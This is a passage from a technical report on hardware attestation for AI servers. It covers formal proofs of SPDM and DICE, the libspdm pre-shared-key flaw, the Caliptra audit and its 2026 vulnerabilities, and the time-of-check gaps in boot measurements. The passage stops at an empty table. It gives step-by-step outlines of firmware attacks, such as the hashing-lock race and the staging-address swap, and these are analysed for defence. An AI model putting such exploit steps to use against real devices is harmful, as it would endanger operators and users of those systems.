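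Cremers and colleagues confirmed the attack on libspdm, DMTF's reference implementation, by changing one function call in an emulated requester. The unmodified responder accepted the session. The flaw was in every version they examined, from 1.0.0 (December 2021) to 2.3.1 (January 2023). They could find only one other accessible implementation that supported pre-shared keys, a Rust version of the library, and it had the same flaw. They did not test physical devices, so their work does not show how many products were vulnerable.

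Running automatically, Tamarin failed to find the attack within four hours. The researchers found it only by exploring the proof interactively. If they had modelled each protocol mode as a fixed sequence of steps, as some other tools encourage, the model would not have allowed the switch between modes, and the proof would have succeeded despite the attack.

### The severity rating and the question of fault

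The 2024 paper identifies the flaw as CVE-2023-31127, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and rates its severity 9.0 out of 10, or "critical". OSV's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023) gives the same score. MITRE's *DMTF-2023-0001* (2023) gives 9.1 from identical inputs, and CVELogic's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023) also shows a second assessment of 8.8. All these scores indicate a serious flaw, but they do not measure how many devices have it. The MITRE record includes a US government assessment from January 2025 that lists no known exploitation.

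The flaw affects only devices that support both certificate sessions and pre-shared-key sessions with a device nonce, and that require mutual authentication. It would not affect a network card that supports only the requests in NVIDIA's documentation, because such a card has no session commands.

Official sources disagree about whether version 2.3.1 is affected. The description in *CVE-2023-31127 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, refers to versions "prior to version 2.3.1". But Cremers and colleagues carried out the attack on 2.3.1, and MITRE lists everything below 2.3.2 as affected. Operators should therefore treat 2.3.1 as vulnerable.

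The sources also disagree about the cause. According to NVD, the SPDM specification "does not contain this vulnerability". Cremers and colleagues write that versions 1.1 to 1.2.1 of the specification allowed the attack.

The text of version 1.2.1 helps explain the disagreement. DMTF required the device to check the final pre-shared-key message against a hash of the earlier messages. It listed the opening request and response of pre-shared-key mode among those messages, without the words "if issued" that it attached to some other entries. The attack omits both messages, so on a strict reading the device cannot build the required hash and should reject the session. This matches NVD's comment that the hashes should have failed.

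Cremers and colleagues instead treated the missing messages as empty. Both sides then hash the same shortened list, and the check succeeds. The reference code did the same. That section of version 1.2.1 did not explicitly require the device to confirm that the session had started in pre-shared-key mode.

The specification was therefore incomplete. It implied that the device should reject the session but did not state the necessary check. The reference code omitted this check, so other implementations could easily have omitted it too.

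### The repair and its proof

Since SPDM 1.3, DMTF has required the device to check that a session's final message uses the same mode the session began in. In libspdm, a flag records whether the session started with a pre-shared key, and the device rejects a final message that does not match.

DMTF also changed a constant in the key calculation for pre-shared-key sessions, so that the two modes derive their keys differently. This change alone would not have stopped the attack, because the device reused stored keys instead of calculating new ones.

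Cremers and colleagues added the flag to their model and proved four properties for the complete protocol: authentication of the device, integrity of its measurements, mutual authentication in every mode, and secrecy of the handshake keys. The proofs took less than three hours on a large server. The four properties do not include forward secrecy, so the evidence for it still comes from the simplified 2023 model.

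The proof does not cover some weaknesses. The flag does not distinguish sessions that use certificates from those that use preloaded public keys, and the researchers advised developers to store the exact mode. They also warned about devices that save memory by storing certificates from several connections together. On such devices, a requester could claim one identity and authenticate with a certificate belonging to another, because certificates do not have to contain a device identifier.

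DMTF warns of a related substitution problem. If a BMC verifies a device's signed measurements and then opens a pre-shared-key session, the protocol does not prove that the same device signed the measurements and joined the session. DMTF therefore advises against this combination unless another mechanism links the two identities.

Both analyses cover SPDM 1.2, and no comparable proof of version 1.3 or 1.4 appears to be public. The existing proofs do not carry over automatically, because Tamarin cannot reuse a proof once the model changes. Version 1.3 added multiple keys per device and more ways to load keys during a protocol run, which Cremers and colleagues singled out as a concern. For version 1.4, a model that assumes perfect signatures would need little change to cover a new signature algorithm, but it would need new rules for the post-quantum key exchange, which works differently from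 the old one.

The SPDM proofs also do not extend to device assignment under TDISP or to Caliptra's circuits. Each would need a proof of its own.

### Verified DICE code

Tamarin checks a model of a protocol, which leaves open whether a program follows the model. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *DICE⋆*, addressed this for DICE by proving properties of the code itself. They wrote a formal specification of DICE and an implementation, and proved that the implementation has these properties:

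- **Functional correctness.** The code does what the formal specification requires.
- **Memory safety.** The code never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use.
- **Resistance to timing and cache attacks.** An attacker cannot learn secrets from how long the code takes or from its use of the processor's cache.

Memory safety is especially valuable in DICE because an error in the earliest code could expose the UDS. The proof also covers the code that creates certificates, but only for part of X.509, the standard certificate format.

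Tao and colleagues built the verified code into the boot firmware of a small commercial microcontroller, the STM32H753ZI. It had little or no effect on code size or start-up time compared with an existing unverified implementation, so speed is a weak reason for a manufacturer to avoid verified code.

Maintenance may be a stronger concern. Mihalcea asked whether current tools can produce verified code that engineers can still read and maintain. He also suggested formally modelling the DICE Protection Environment while its specification was still in draft.

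The results apply only to this implementation. A manufacturer that writes its own DICE code gets no assurance from them, even if it follows the same standard.

### Failures that the proofs do not cover

Coding errors are the clearest omission from the SPDM proofs. A Tamarin model has no memory buffers or length fields, so analyzing it cannot reveal buffer overflows in an implementation. Finding such errors requires code audits or proofs like those for DICE⋆. Even a proof about source code assumes that the compiler and processor work correctly.

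These models also exclude physical attacks. In the SPDM analyses, the attacker cannot open the chip to read its key or use an electrical pulse to make the processor skip a check. The DICE⋆ proof covers timing and cache attacks, but not attacks that measure the chip's power use.

A proof can also start from the wrong assumptions about the attacker. When Cremers and colleagues replaced the perfect cryptography in their 2023 model with broken algorithms, authentication properties such as measurement integrity failed. They left to future work a detailed analysis of attacks that force the two sides to negotiate a weak algorithm.

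A proof can cover hardware replacement if its model includes that attack. *PA-Boot* (2022) does this for its own protocol, not for SPDM or DICE. The processors in a multiprocessor machine use the protocol to authenticate one another at start-up, and a proof with 306 lemmas and theorems establishes that it detects replaced processors and tampered certificates.

Finally, the proofs assume that the people and devices holding the keys are honest. In the SPDM model, the attacker can obtain a certificate that links a real device's name to the attacker's own key, as a thief with a manufacturer's signing key could. The condition Honest(pk) then fails, and the formula guarantees nothing about measurements signed with that key. The formula also does not require a measurement to be true, so a false hash signed by malicious firmware on a genuine device satisfies it.

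## Code audits and vulnerability records

The SPDM proofs do not cover coding mistakes, so evidence about such mistakes has to come from reviewing and testing the code. For Caliptra, the main public evidence is a 2023 audit and five vulnerability records from the summer of 2026.

### The 2023 audit of Caliptra

Kisliakov and colleagues, who raised the loader problem, reported 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the audit in August and September 2023. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), they examined the read-only memory code and updatable firmware of Caliptra version 0.9, months before the first full release. The circuit design was outside their scope, but they consulted it where necessary.

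Eleven findings concerned Caliptra's version of the DICE Protection Environment, the service that holds a tree of identities for other parts of the chip. The consultants had to check this code against an outdated specification, because only members of the Trusted Computing Group could see the current draft.

Because of the high-risk fault in this service, Caliptra could change a setting in a parent identity when a component derived a new identity from it. That setting affected the keys of every other branch of the tree below the parent. If a network driver requested a certificate and another component derived an identity before the driver requested its signature, Caliptra could sign with a key that did not match the certificate. The verifier would then reject a genuine device. The developers fixed the fault by deleting two lines of code.

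A medium-risk fault in Caliptra could give firmware a false ancestry. Caliptra kept identities in a 24-slot table. When a component destroyed an identity, Caliptra freed its slot but left the identity's children pointing to that slot. If an unrelated component later filled the slot, Caliptra would certify the children as its descendants.

An attacker could also guess the handles that authorise commands by timing Caliptra's responses. Each handle was 16 bytes long, and Caliptra's comparison stopped at the first wrong byte, so an attacker could work out one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts under ideal conditions. A stolen handle worked only from the part of the host chip it was issued to. Any part of the host chip could also fill all 24 slots and lock the others out.

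### The race between checking and loading

The other high-risk finding was in the fixed code that verifies Caliptra's own firmware. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the host chip, and a lock was there to keep them from using it at the same time. To find out whether it held the lock, Caliptra read two registers, one after the other. The first showed whether anyone held the lock, and the second showed whether the host did. A malicious host could exploit the gap:

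1. The host sends a firmware package with malicious code where the official firmware should be. The official firmware is still in the package, but further along.
2. The host takes the lock before Caliptra's first read and releases it before the second. Caliptra concludes that it holds the lock itself.
3. The host takes the lock again and makes the circuit hash the official firmware.
4. Caliptra reads the hash, finds that it matches the signed list, and starts the malicious code.

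The loader problem allows a malicious host to misreport its own firmware. This race would also have allowed the host to replace Caliptra's firmware. The developers prevented this by verifying firmware with a second hashing circuit that the host cannot access.

### Strengths, gaps and the retest

Kisliakov and colleagues praised Caliptra's use of Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. They found only one such error, a log that could overflow into the log next to it, and rated it low-risk. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its protections in blocks marked "unsafe", and Caliptra had hundreds of these. The consultants did not have time to read them all, so they focused on those an attacker could reach from outside.

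The auditors also praised the command mailbox. Its circuits enforce the order of the steps, limit the length of each message and copy the message before Caliptra acts on it. An attacker therefore cannot change a command between its check and its use, whereas the hashing circuit allowed data to be changed in that interval.

Protection against induced faults, such as those from electrical pulses, was weaker. Caliptra's defence surrounds selected functions with random delays and a counter. If a pulse makes the processor skip part of the sequence, the counter comes out wrong and the chip halts. The consultants found several gaps:

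- The defence covered only functions that a developer had marked, and only in the fixed code. Nobody had marked the function that decides whether to apply the rollback check.
- It did not protect reads from fuses and registers, where a pulse could flip a bit in the value that the processor receives.
- Some repeated checks ran a fixed number of cycles apart, so an attacker who could disturb the first check could also time a pulse for the second.

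They recommended sensors in the chip that detect abnormal voltage or timing, because software can only lower the success rate of each attempt.

The consultants returned in the week of 9 October to test the repairs. They found the problem with repeated checks then, and the developers fixed it within days. The report's summary lists every finding as fixed, although its table marks one informational item "Risk Accepted". The larger recommendation, to add sensors, was for a future hardware revision.

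### What an OCP SAFE review covers

The audit was part of the Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (OCP SAFE). Cloud companies had previously hired their own auditors to examine suppliers' firmware. According to Microsoft, usually only the company that commissioned an audit gained assurance from it. Microsoft and Google helped set up a common process whose results manufacturers could publish.

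Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe three levels of review:

| Scope | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Flaws that let an attacker compromise a component |
| 2 | Interactions between components |
| 3 | Resistance to physical attacks, sometimes with tests on hardware |

Each level includes the ones before it. A review has no pass mark. The manufacturer decides whether to publish the short report, which it needs to claim an endorsement. The endorsement covers one firmware release on one product, so a new release needs a review of what has changed. Buyers should check the scope, the version and any open issues. They cannot tell how many reviews manufacturers have kept private.

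NCC Group helped design the programme and sells reviews under it. Its account is well informed, but the company has a commercial interest in the programme's success.

### Five vulnerabilities in 2026

Between late June and early August 2026, the Caliptra project published five vulnerabilities. All of them affect only version 2.x:

| Record | Fault | Possible result | Location | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
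| CVE-2026-5818 | Code misinterprets a function's result | Unapproved firmware starts on the control unit | Changeable firmware | 7.2, high |
| CVE-2026-6458 | An integrity tag omits the start of the data | Changes to encrypted data go unnoticed | Changeable firmware | 5.1, medium |
| CVE-2026-7328 | Three commands accept unchecked memory addresses | Caliptra stops responding | Changeable firmware | 6.8, medium |
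| CVE-2026-11835 | An update accepts an unchecked memory address | Altered firmware runs inside Caliptra | Fixed code | 5.6, medium |
| CVE-2026-11836 | A debug permission is not tied to one chip | Debug mode opens on the wrong chip | Fixed code and changeable firmware | 1.8, low |

The flaw with the highest score affects live updates, which replace the control unit's firmware while the host chip keeps running. The coding error let an attacker who already had high privileges bypass Caliptra's check of the new firmware against the signed manifest. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026), a copy of the official record, credits the discovery to NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team and lists firmware 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 as fixed.

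The description in OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) lists version 2.0.1 as vulnerable, but the machine-readable part of the same entry lists it as the fix, so operators who rely on automated scanners should check the version themselves.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists a security version number (SVN) of 0 for all 2.0 and 2.1 firmware. If a chip maker keeps that number in its own signed images, the fuse check will not stop an attacker from rolling the firmware back to a flawed release.

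NVIDIA's team also found CVE-2026-6458, which affects an encryption service that Caliptra offers to the host. The service produces a tag that should reveal any change to the encrypted data. OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026) explains that the tag did not cover the first batch of data when the service was used in one particular way. The flaw does not affect signatures on attestation reports.

CVE-2026-7328 allows a privileged attacker on the chip to make Caliptra unavailable. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) adds that any further harm depends on how the chip maker connected Caliptra to the rest of the chip.

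CVE-2026-11836 allows a small-scale substitution attack. To enter debug mode, a chip in service sends its identifier and a fresh random number to the manufacturer's signing service, which signs a permission containing both. Caliptra verified the signature but did not check that the identifier was its own. Someone with access to the signing service could therefore obtain a permission in chip A's name and use it on chip B. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026), this works only between chips that trust the same debug key, and the random number still prevents anyone from reusing an old permission. CHIPS Alliance's specification of the fixed code lists the checks on a debug permission, but the list omits comparing the identifiers. A reviewer who tested the code against that list could easily have missed the flaw.

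### False measurements in CVE-2026-11835

CVE-2026-11835 matters most for attestation because it allows the firmware to change while the chip's report stays the same. When Caliptra updates its main firmware without a full restart, its ROM code reads the new image from memory, verifies it and copies it into the memory Caliptra runs from. The chip maker sets aside an area for the waiting image, but the ROM code did not check that the address it received was in that area.

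An attacker could supply the address of memory they control, leave the official image there until Caliptra had verified it, and alter it before Caliptra copied it. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) states that attestation "continues to report the originally verified image digest". A boot measurement normally describes the code when it is loaded, but here it would be wrong even then. Keys derived from that measurement would also match those of the official firmware, violating DICE's rule that altered code receives different keys.

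The attack has three preconditions:

- The chip uses subsystem mode and has version 2.1.0 or 2.1.1 of the fixed code.
- The attacker already controls the control unit's firmware.
- That firmware can write to memory that Caliptra can read and that the host's circuits leave unprotected.

These conditions help explain why the Caliptra project rated the vulnerability medium, at 5.6. The project also scored it as causing no harm to systems outside Caliptra. If a remote verifier releases secret data because of a false report, the harm could be much worse than "medium" suggests. NVD had not published its own score by late October. OpenCVE's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) includes a US government assessment that lists no known exploitation.

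The attacker should not be able to obtain the device identity key, because the fixed code clears it during a full restart, before any changeable firmware runs. A full restart should also remove the altered firmware, because Caliptra loads and verifies everything again. The attacker would then have to take over the control unit and repeat the attack.

The flaw is in code that manufacturers cannot change after they make the chip. Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists version 2.1.2 as unaffected, but only chips not yet manufactured can use that version. Owners of existing chips can keep the control unit's firmware up to date, and the manufacturer may be able to restrict the memory the unit can write to. Raising the security version number (SVN) would not exclude the faulty code, because only changeable firmware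 has an SVN. The same applies to the copy of the debug flaw in the unchangeable code. The records name no products that contain the affected versions, and the record for CVE-2026-11835 does not credit a finder.

The flaw closely resembles the race from 2023:

| | Race in the 2023 audit | CVE-2026-11835 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 0.9 | 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 |
| Attacker | Malicious host chip | Compromised control unit |
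| Method | Make Caliptra use the hash of a different image | Change the image after Caliptra has hashed it |
| Result | Unsigned code runs | Unsigned code runs |
| Discovered | Before the first full release | After release |
| Rating | High, on NCC Group's scale | Medium, on the standard scale |

The two ratings use different scales, so the later flaw is not necessarily less serious. In both cases, Caliptra relied on something that the rest of the chip could still change. The safe order is to copy the image into private memory, then hash and run that copy.

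In version 2.1, Caliptra's mailbox shrank to 16 kilobytes (16,384 bytes) in subsystem mode. The keys, signatures and other fields at the front of a firmware image alone take up 16,588 bytes, so the image has to be held elsewhere. CHIPS Alliance lists an "External Staging Area" among the version's new features, and this seems to have reopened a gap that the protected mailbox had closed. Kisliakov and colleagues had also warned in 2023 that a malicious host might interfere with Caliptra's update code by triggering a reset halfway through an update.

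### A library bug and a closed design

CVE-2023-32690 is an ordinary coding error in libspdm, unlike the cross-protocol attack on the library, and it lets the device attack the requester. Early in an SPDM exchange, the device sends a number n that sets how long the requester should wait for cryptographic operations. The limit is 2ⁿ microseconds, so n = 20 means about one second. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-32690*, the library stored this number without checking it.

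If n is 64 or more, the result does not fit in a 64-bit variable, and the C language does not define what happens next. Intruder, a security company, lists the bug's severity as 7.5 out of 10, affecting only availability. A counterfeit card could send such a number before the BMC checks any signature. Version 2.3.3 fixes the bug, and a requester can also avoid it by ending the exchange when n is too large.

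Closed designs also have serious flaws. AMD's processors run microcode, low-level instructions that AMD can update after sale. The processors should accept only updates that AMD has signed, but researchers at Google found a vulnerability, known as EntrySign, that bypasses this check. A signature check normally starts by hashing the data. Openwall (2025) quotes the researchers' explanation that AMD had used CMAC instead of a hash function. CMAC is a checksum that depends on a secret key, and anyone who knows the key can construct different data with the same checksum.

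The key was an example from NIST's public documentation, which AMD had used since the first generation of its Zen processors, according to TechSpot. An attacker with administrator rights could therefore install microcode that AMD had never approved. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and says that a complete fix requires a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer. Processors already sold can receive that update, but Caliptra's faulty ROM code cannot be changed in chips that contain it.

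### Interpreting the number of flaws

Microsoft argues for open hardware on the grounds that outsiders can check it. Bryankel (2025) writes in *Caliptra 2.1* that every release follows a peer-reviewed test plan, outside firms carry out formal verification, and the project publishes its tests and results.

The unfavourable reading of the 2026 records is that five flaws got through these checks. Some were basic, such as misinterpreting a function's result or failing to check an address, and one resembled a race condition the project had seen three years earlier. All five are in version 2, which added many functions to a block whose security depends partly on being small.

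On a favourable reading, people found the flaws because they were looking for them. AMD used a published example key through five generations of processors, although anyone who could read the code might have recognised it. Caliptra's records identify the faulty function and the affected versions, so a chip maker can check its own copy. However, NVIDIA is one of Caliptra's founders and would have had access to the code even if the project had been closed. NVIDIA's two discoveries are therefore better evidence for sharing code among several large companies than for publishing it.

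The number of published flaws depends on how many people search and how much they disclose, and the maker of a closed design can repair a flaw without announcing it, so the count cannot settle whether open or closed designs are more secure. The records show that a first release of Caliptra's read-only code can contain serious errors despite extensive testing. Since nobody can correct that code in a finished chip, an independent review is most useful before manufacture.

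Raw counts from automated tools are even harder to interpret. Caspia Technologies (2026) announced that its scanner had found 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority problems in Caliptra's circuit design, which has over 300,000 lines of code. Caspia, which sells the scanner, described only one type of problem, internal states that an induced fault could easily confuse. This fits the weakness NCC Group identified. Without the full list, however, outsiders cannot tell how many of the findings an attacker could use.

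### What the source code leaves out

Auditors need to inspect the compiled program as well as the source code, because the compiler can change what programmers wrote. Kisliakov and colleagues found lines in Caliptra that erased temporary data from memory. The compiler was free to remove the erasure because the program never used that memory again. The data was not sensitive in the cases they examined, and the developers corrected the code.

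The chip maker then has to put that program into the chip unchanged and connect it correctly. Keysight's *Caliptra™ Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* says that a product must complete a trademark audit before its maker can claim it uses Caliptra. This gives buyers some protection, but two chips with identical Caliptra code can still differ in which vulnerabilities affect them. CVE-2026-11835, for instance, depends on memory protection that each chip maker designs for itself.

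A finished chip may also have undocumented functions. Oxide (2021), a server maker, found one in an NXP chip that could alter the behaviour of the chip's read-only code. The function is useful for fixing bugs after manufacture, but unprivileged software could also use it to gain higher privileges. Oxide needed experiments on the physical chip to show that the changes were cleared by a reset and therefore could not persist to defeat secure boot.

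Checking resistance to electrical pulses also requires tests on hardware. Kondziela and colleagues describe a recent review in which testers induced faults in a device's main chip to try to bypass its secure boot. The testers quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

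## What boot measurements miss in a running device

An attacker who finds a flaw the auditors missed will often exploit it while the device is running. Most devices hash their firmware when they load it, so an attack on the running code leaves the hash unchanged.

### One network card over two hours

Suppose a network card hashes its firmware only at boot, and an attacker knows of a bug in the way it handles incoming traffic:

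| Time | Event | Code in memory | Hash in the report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The card boots | Official | | |
| 9:05 | The BMC attests the card | Official | Official | Pass |
| 10:00 | The attacker exploits the bug and alters the code in memory | Altered | | |
| 10:05 | The BMC attests the card again | Altered | Official | Pass |
| 11:00 | The card restarts and reloads its stored firmware | Official | | |
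| 11:05 | The BMC attests the card a third time | Official | Official | Pass |

The 10:05 report has a new signature over a new nonce, but its hash dates from 9:00. The 11:05 report is accurate but contains no trace of the hour when the attacker controlled the card.

Researchers call the gap between measuring code and relying on that measurement a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Hashing the code on request narrows the gap but does not close it. As *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) points out, the resulting report describes the code only at the moment the hash is calculated. Malware can therefore escape detection by removing itself before each check.

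### Fresh signatures and fresh measurements

In SPDM, the capability bit MEAS_FRESH_CAP shows whether a device can take new measurements on request. Under DMTF's *DSP0274 1.4.0*, a device that sets the bit must always return new measurements. A device that does not set it may return measurements from its last reset.

NVIDIA (2025) lists support for certificates, challenges and signed measurements on its network cards, but not for MEAS_FRESH_CAP. The cards' measurements may therefore date from the last reset, although NVIDIA does not say so directly in the documentation.

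Even a fresh hash is unreliable if an attacker controls the code that computes it, because that code can return the expected value. DMTF also leaves the scope of each measurement to the manufacturer, so a device could hash the copy of the firmware in flash memory instead of the copy it is running. The first three measurements in NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* are a firmware version number, a hash of changeable firmware and a hash of the firmware's configuration. A verifier would need to know which copy of the firmware the card hashes, and when.

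### A device that passed after a restart

Restarting the device usually helps because it makes the device measure its firmware again. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber, 2022) shows that a restart is not always enough.

Researchers implemented DICE on the nRF52840, a small Bluetooth microcontroller, and planted a memory bug in its firmware. They exploited the bug over a network to alter the stored firmware and save a copy of the valid alias key. After a restart, the chip measured the altered firmware and derived a different key, as DICE requires. The altered firmware signed with the saved key instead of the new one, and the verifier accepted the signature and certificate.

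DICE gives altered code a new key but cannot force the code to use it. The attack worked because ordinary firmware could read the alias key and the device had no secure boot to stop the altered firmware from starting. Caliptra's key vault should prevent an attacker from copying a key this way.

The bug was artificial, so the experiment does not show how common such flaws are. However, small devices often lack the usual defences against them. Hristozov and colleagues cite a 2019 survey that included 20 operating systems for such devices. Only three could stop the processor from running data as code, and none randomised the layout of memory.

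Hristozov and colleagues compare several countermeasures:

- **Fixing the bug.** A device that cannot attest with the corrected release's alias key is still running malware. This works only after someone has found the bug, and an update that leaves the bug in place lets the attacker steal the new key too.
- **Secure boot with a forced reset.** A timer restarts the device unless a server keeps sending it authenticated tokens. The timer needs a separate processor or an isolated part of the main one.
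- **A new input at each boot.** The device mixes a counter or a nonce from the verifier into the alias key, so a key saved before the restart no longer works.
- **Attesting before going online.** The device signs its report first and erases the key before it accepts any network traffic.

The last two need little extra hardware, but every new attestation requires a restart.

### The reach of each remedy

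A server operator has a wider choice of remedies:

| Remedy | Effect | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attestation | Reveals altered stored firmware after the device has restarted with it | Changes in memory since boot |
| Reset before attestation | Clears malicious code from memory and forces a new measurement | Anything the attacker did before the reset |
| Measurement of settings and debug state | Reveals unsafe settings and open debug access | Attacks that need neither |
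| Re-measurement by a separate engine | Reveals altered code in the memory that the engine reads | Misuse of unaltered code, and changes undone before the next scan |
| Locked code memory | Prevents changes to the code after loading | Misuse of unaltered code |
| Encrypted session that ends at reset | Reveals that the device has restarted or that someone has replaced it | A compromise that leaves the session running |

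Reports of debug state can cover some of the time between checks. SPDM has separate bits for debugging that is active now and debugging that has been active at any time since the last reset. If a device supports the second kind of bit, closing the debug port before a check does not hide the earlier access.

The engine that re-measures firmware has to be independent of that firmware. Caliptra is a natural candidate because it has its own processor and memory, but CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra's core to detect corruption only in itself. A chip maker can use Caliptra's measurement service to build detection for the rest of the chip, but a product that contains Caliptra does not necessarily rescan the host's memory.

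The microcontroller in the DICE experiment can lock parts of its flash memory until the next restart. Hristozov and colleagues locked the UDS and the boot layer but left the application's code writable. Locking that code too would have stopped them from altering it, but they could still have controlled the program until the next restart, because they had taken control by chaining together short pieces of code already in the firmware.

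If a verifier attests a device inside an encrypted session and keeps the session open, later messages under the same keys indicate that the verifier is still talking to that device and that the device has not reset. But malicious code that takes over the running firmware may be able to use those keys too.

### Monitors for running code

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) presents RATA, a small circuit that records when a device's program memory last changed. In one version, the circuit reads the time from a clock and stores it where no software can alter it. The device includes that time in every attestation report, and the verifier compares it with the time of the last authorised update. If the last authorised update was on 1 March and the report gives 4 March, somebody changed the code without permission, even if they have since restored it. Another version needs no clock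 on the device because it uses the verifier's record of when it issued each challenge.

RATA's two versions add less than 5% to the logic and registers of the design they extend, and they use no processor time. One version needs 128 bits of storage and the other 512. These figures are for the MSP430, a microcontroller that can address only 64 kilobytes of memory. RATA's circuit detects any write to the memory it monitors, but not an attack that misuses the existing code without changing it.

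*OAT* (2018) addresses that kind of attack by recording the path a program takes. An isolated part of the processor logs each branch and jump, computes a hash over the function returns, and checks critical data for tampering. A verifier can then check whether the program's code permits that path. *OAT* slowed five embedded programs by an average of 2.7%. The shortest operation took 2.66 seconds instead of 2.55, and the recorder needed less than 10 kilobytes of memory.

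These results measure overhead, not the detection rate for real attacks, which would depend on whether an attack touches the code, path or data being observed. They are also hard to extend to servers. A network card handling millions of packets a second would produce a far longer record than these programs did, and the verifier would need a detailed model of the card's firmware to check it.

### Attestation and secrecy in NVIDIA's H100

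In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined attestation on the H100, an NVIDIA GPU for AI. They tested one GPU in confidential computing mode, which extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to the GPU.

The GPU's driver, running in the virtual machine, opens an SPDM session with the GPU. The two sides derive 44 keys from the session's secret, with separate keys for different engines and directions of traffic. A verifier in the virtual machine then checks the GPU's certificate chain, queries NVIDIA's online service to see whether any certificate has been revoked, and requests the signed report.

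The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a format code, a size and a hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. The verifier downloads signed reference values for the driver and firmware versions and compares every record with them. If all the records match, the user can put the GPU into its ready state. A record does not include the time of the measurement, so it alone does not show whether the GPU computed the hash at boot or on request.

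NVIDIA's later Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic between GPUs and release their session keys only after attestation succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This effectively prevents work from starting before a GPU passes attestation, but a successful check cannot detect a later compromise.

Most of the firmware is secret, so Gu and colleagues had to infer how the GPU works from intercepted traffic, open-source drivers and patents. An NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents name different internal processors as the one responsible for attestation. The researchers could not see how one of these processors starts, or how the closed part of NVIDIA's software protects users' data on its way to the GPU.

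They could test the firewall meant to keep the host out of the GPU's control registers. They read about 4.2 million fields with confidential computing off and then on. The share that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields. The firewall hides most of the registers, but without public documentation, nobody outside NVIDIA can tell whether the remaining 1,042 fields are harmless.

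Gu and colleagues also found unencrypted bookkeeping data in memory that the driver and GPU share. The commands are encrypted, but a malicious host could change the pointers to them and so reorder, repeat or omit some. That would change what the GPU does without changing any firmware, so the 64 hashes would still match. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. They tested only this GPU model and two driver versions, and newer products may behave differently.

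### Live firmware updates

Manufacturers can also change running code legitimately. A live update, which needs no full restart, leaves the boot measurement out of date unless the device replaces it.

SPDM has several provisions for this:

- **Before the update takes effect**, the verifier can request the pending measurements and compare them with the reference values for the new release.
- **After it takes effect**, the device must ignore or reject requests outside a session until the verifier starts the exchange again from GET_VERSION.
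- **Inside an encrypted session**, the outcome depends on a setting that the requester chose at the start. The device either has to end the session or may follow its own policy, such as ending it only if the update changes the security version number (SVN) of the firmware that manages sessions.
- **In the measurement extension log**, the device can add an entry for the update and include it in a signed running hash.

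A verifier can use the log to detect a flawed release that ran only between two checks, as it can with Caliptra's history of its own firmware. If an update happens after the verifier gets the signed running hash but before it gets the log, the two do not match, and the verifier has to request the hash again.

DMTF makes the log optional and lets manufacturers decide which events to record and whether the log survives a reset. Logs from two devices may therefore be very different.

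During a live update of the control unit, its running firmware sends Caliptra a request to activate the new image, and Caliptra then starts the control unit's reset sequence, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*. Caliptra can therefore check the new code before it runs, although CVE-2026-5818 and CVE-2026-11835 were both flaws in checks during live updates.

All these records depend on the update going through the official procedure, so an attacker who changes code by exploiting a bug does not trigger a log entry or end the session.

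### The value of a daily check

Checking every GPU once a day gives good evidence about firmware that persists. A passing report is evidence that a device with a certified key responded that day and that the last firmware it measured was an approved release. It can also show that debugging has been off since the last reset. It does not show that the approved code was still in control during the check, or what the GPU ran in the 24 hours between checks.

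Restarting each GPU just before the check makes the report more informative. With working secure boot, the restart removes malicious code that exists only in memory, and the hash is then only minutes old. But the attacker can break in again if the bug is still there. If that takes five minutes after a daily restart, the attacker controls the GPU for 1,435 of the day's 1,440 minutes. Daily restarts also interrupt long training runs, so operators have a reason to avoid them.

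A fixed schedule is especially weak against an owner who wants to deceive an outside verifier. If the chip still accepts an older signed release, the owner could run it between checks and return to the approved one shortly before each check. Checking at unpredictable times would make this riskier for the owner. A log that records every reset and is preserved across resets would also help, because the verifier could ask about restarts the owner had not reported.

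## Server components that do not attest

Attestation covers only the parts that can produce a signed report. An AI server also contains parts that run firmware but whose manufacturers document no such report. Some of these parts carry the GPUs' traffic or control their power.

### Attestation in two NVIDIA designs

NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* lists 70 firmware entries for a DGX B300. Seven are for external roots of trust, which are separate security chips that each guard one part's firmware. They guard the BIOS, the FPGA, both NVSwitches, a network card that manages the links between GPUs, and two BMCs, one for the server and one for the GPU board. The CPLDs, PCIe switches and power supplies have no such entry. They may still be able to attest, since the GPUs have no such entry either and NVIDIA's GPUs do attest.

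The GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, is better documented. NVIDIA lists every attesting part of its switch tray, the unit that connects the GPUs to one another. Five external roots of trust answer SPDM requests, and a TPM reports separately on the bootloaders and some UEFI settings.

The table combines the two designs and adds the retimer from the DGX B200. "Undocumented" means NVIDIA's attestation documents do not cover the part.

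| Part | Location of the identity key | Measurements | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
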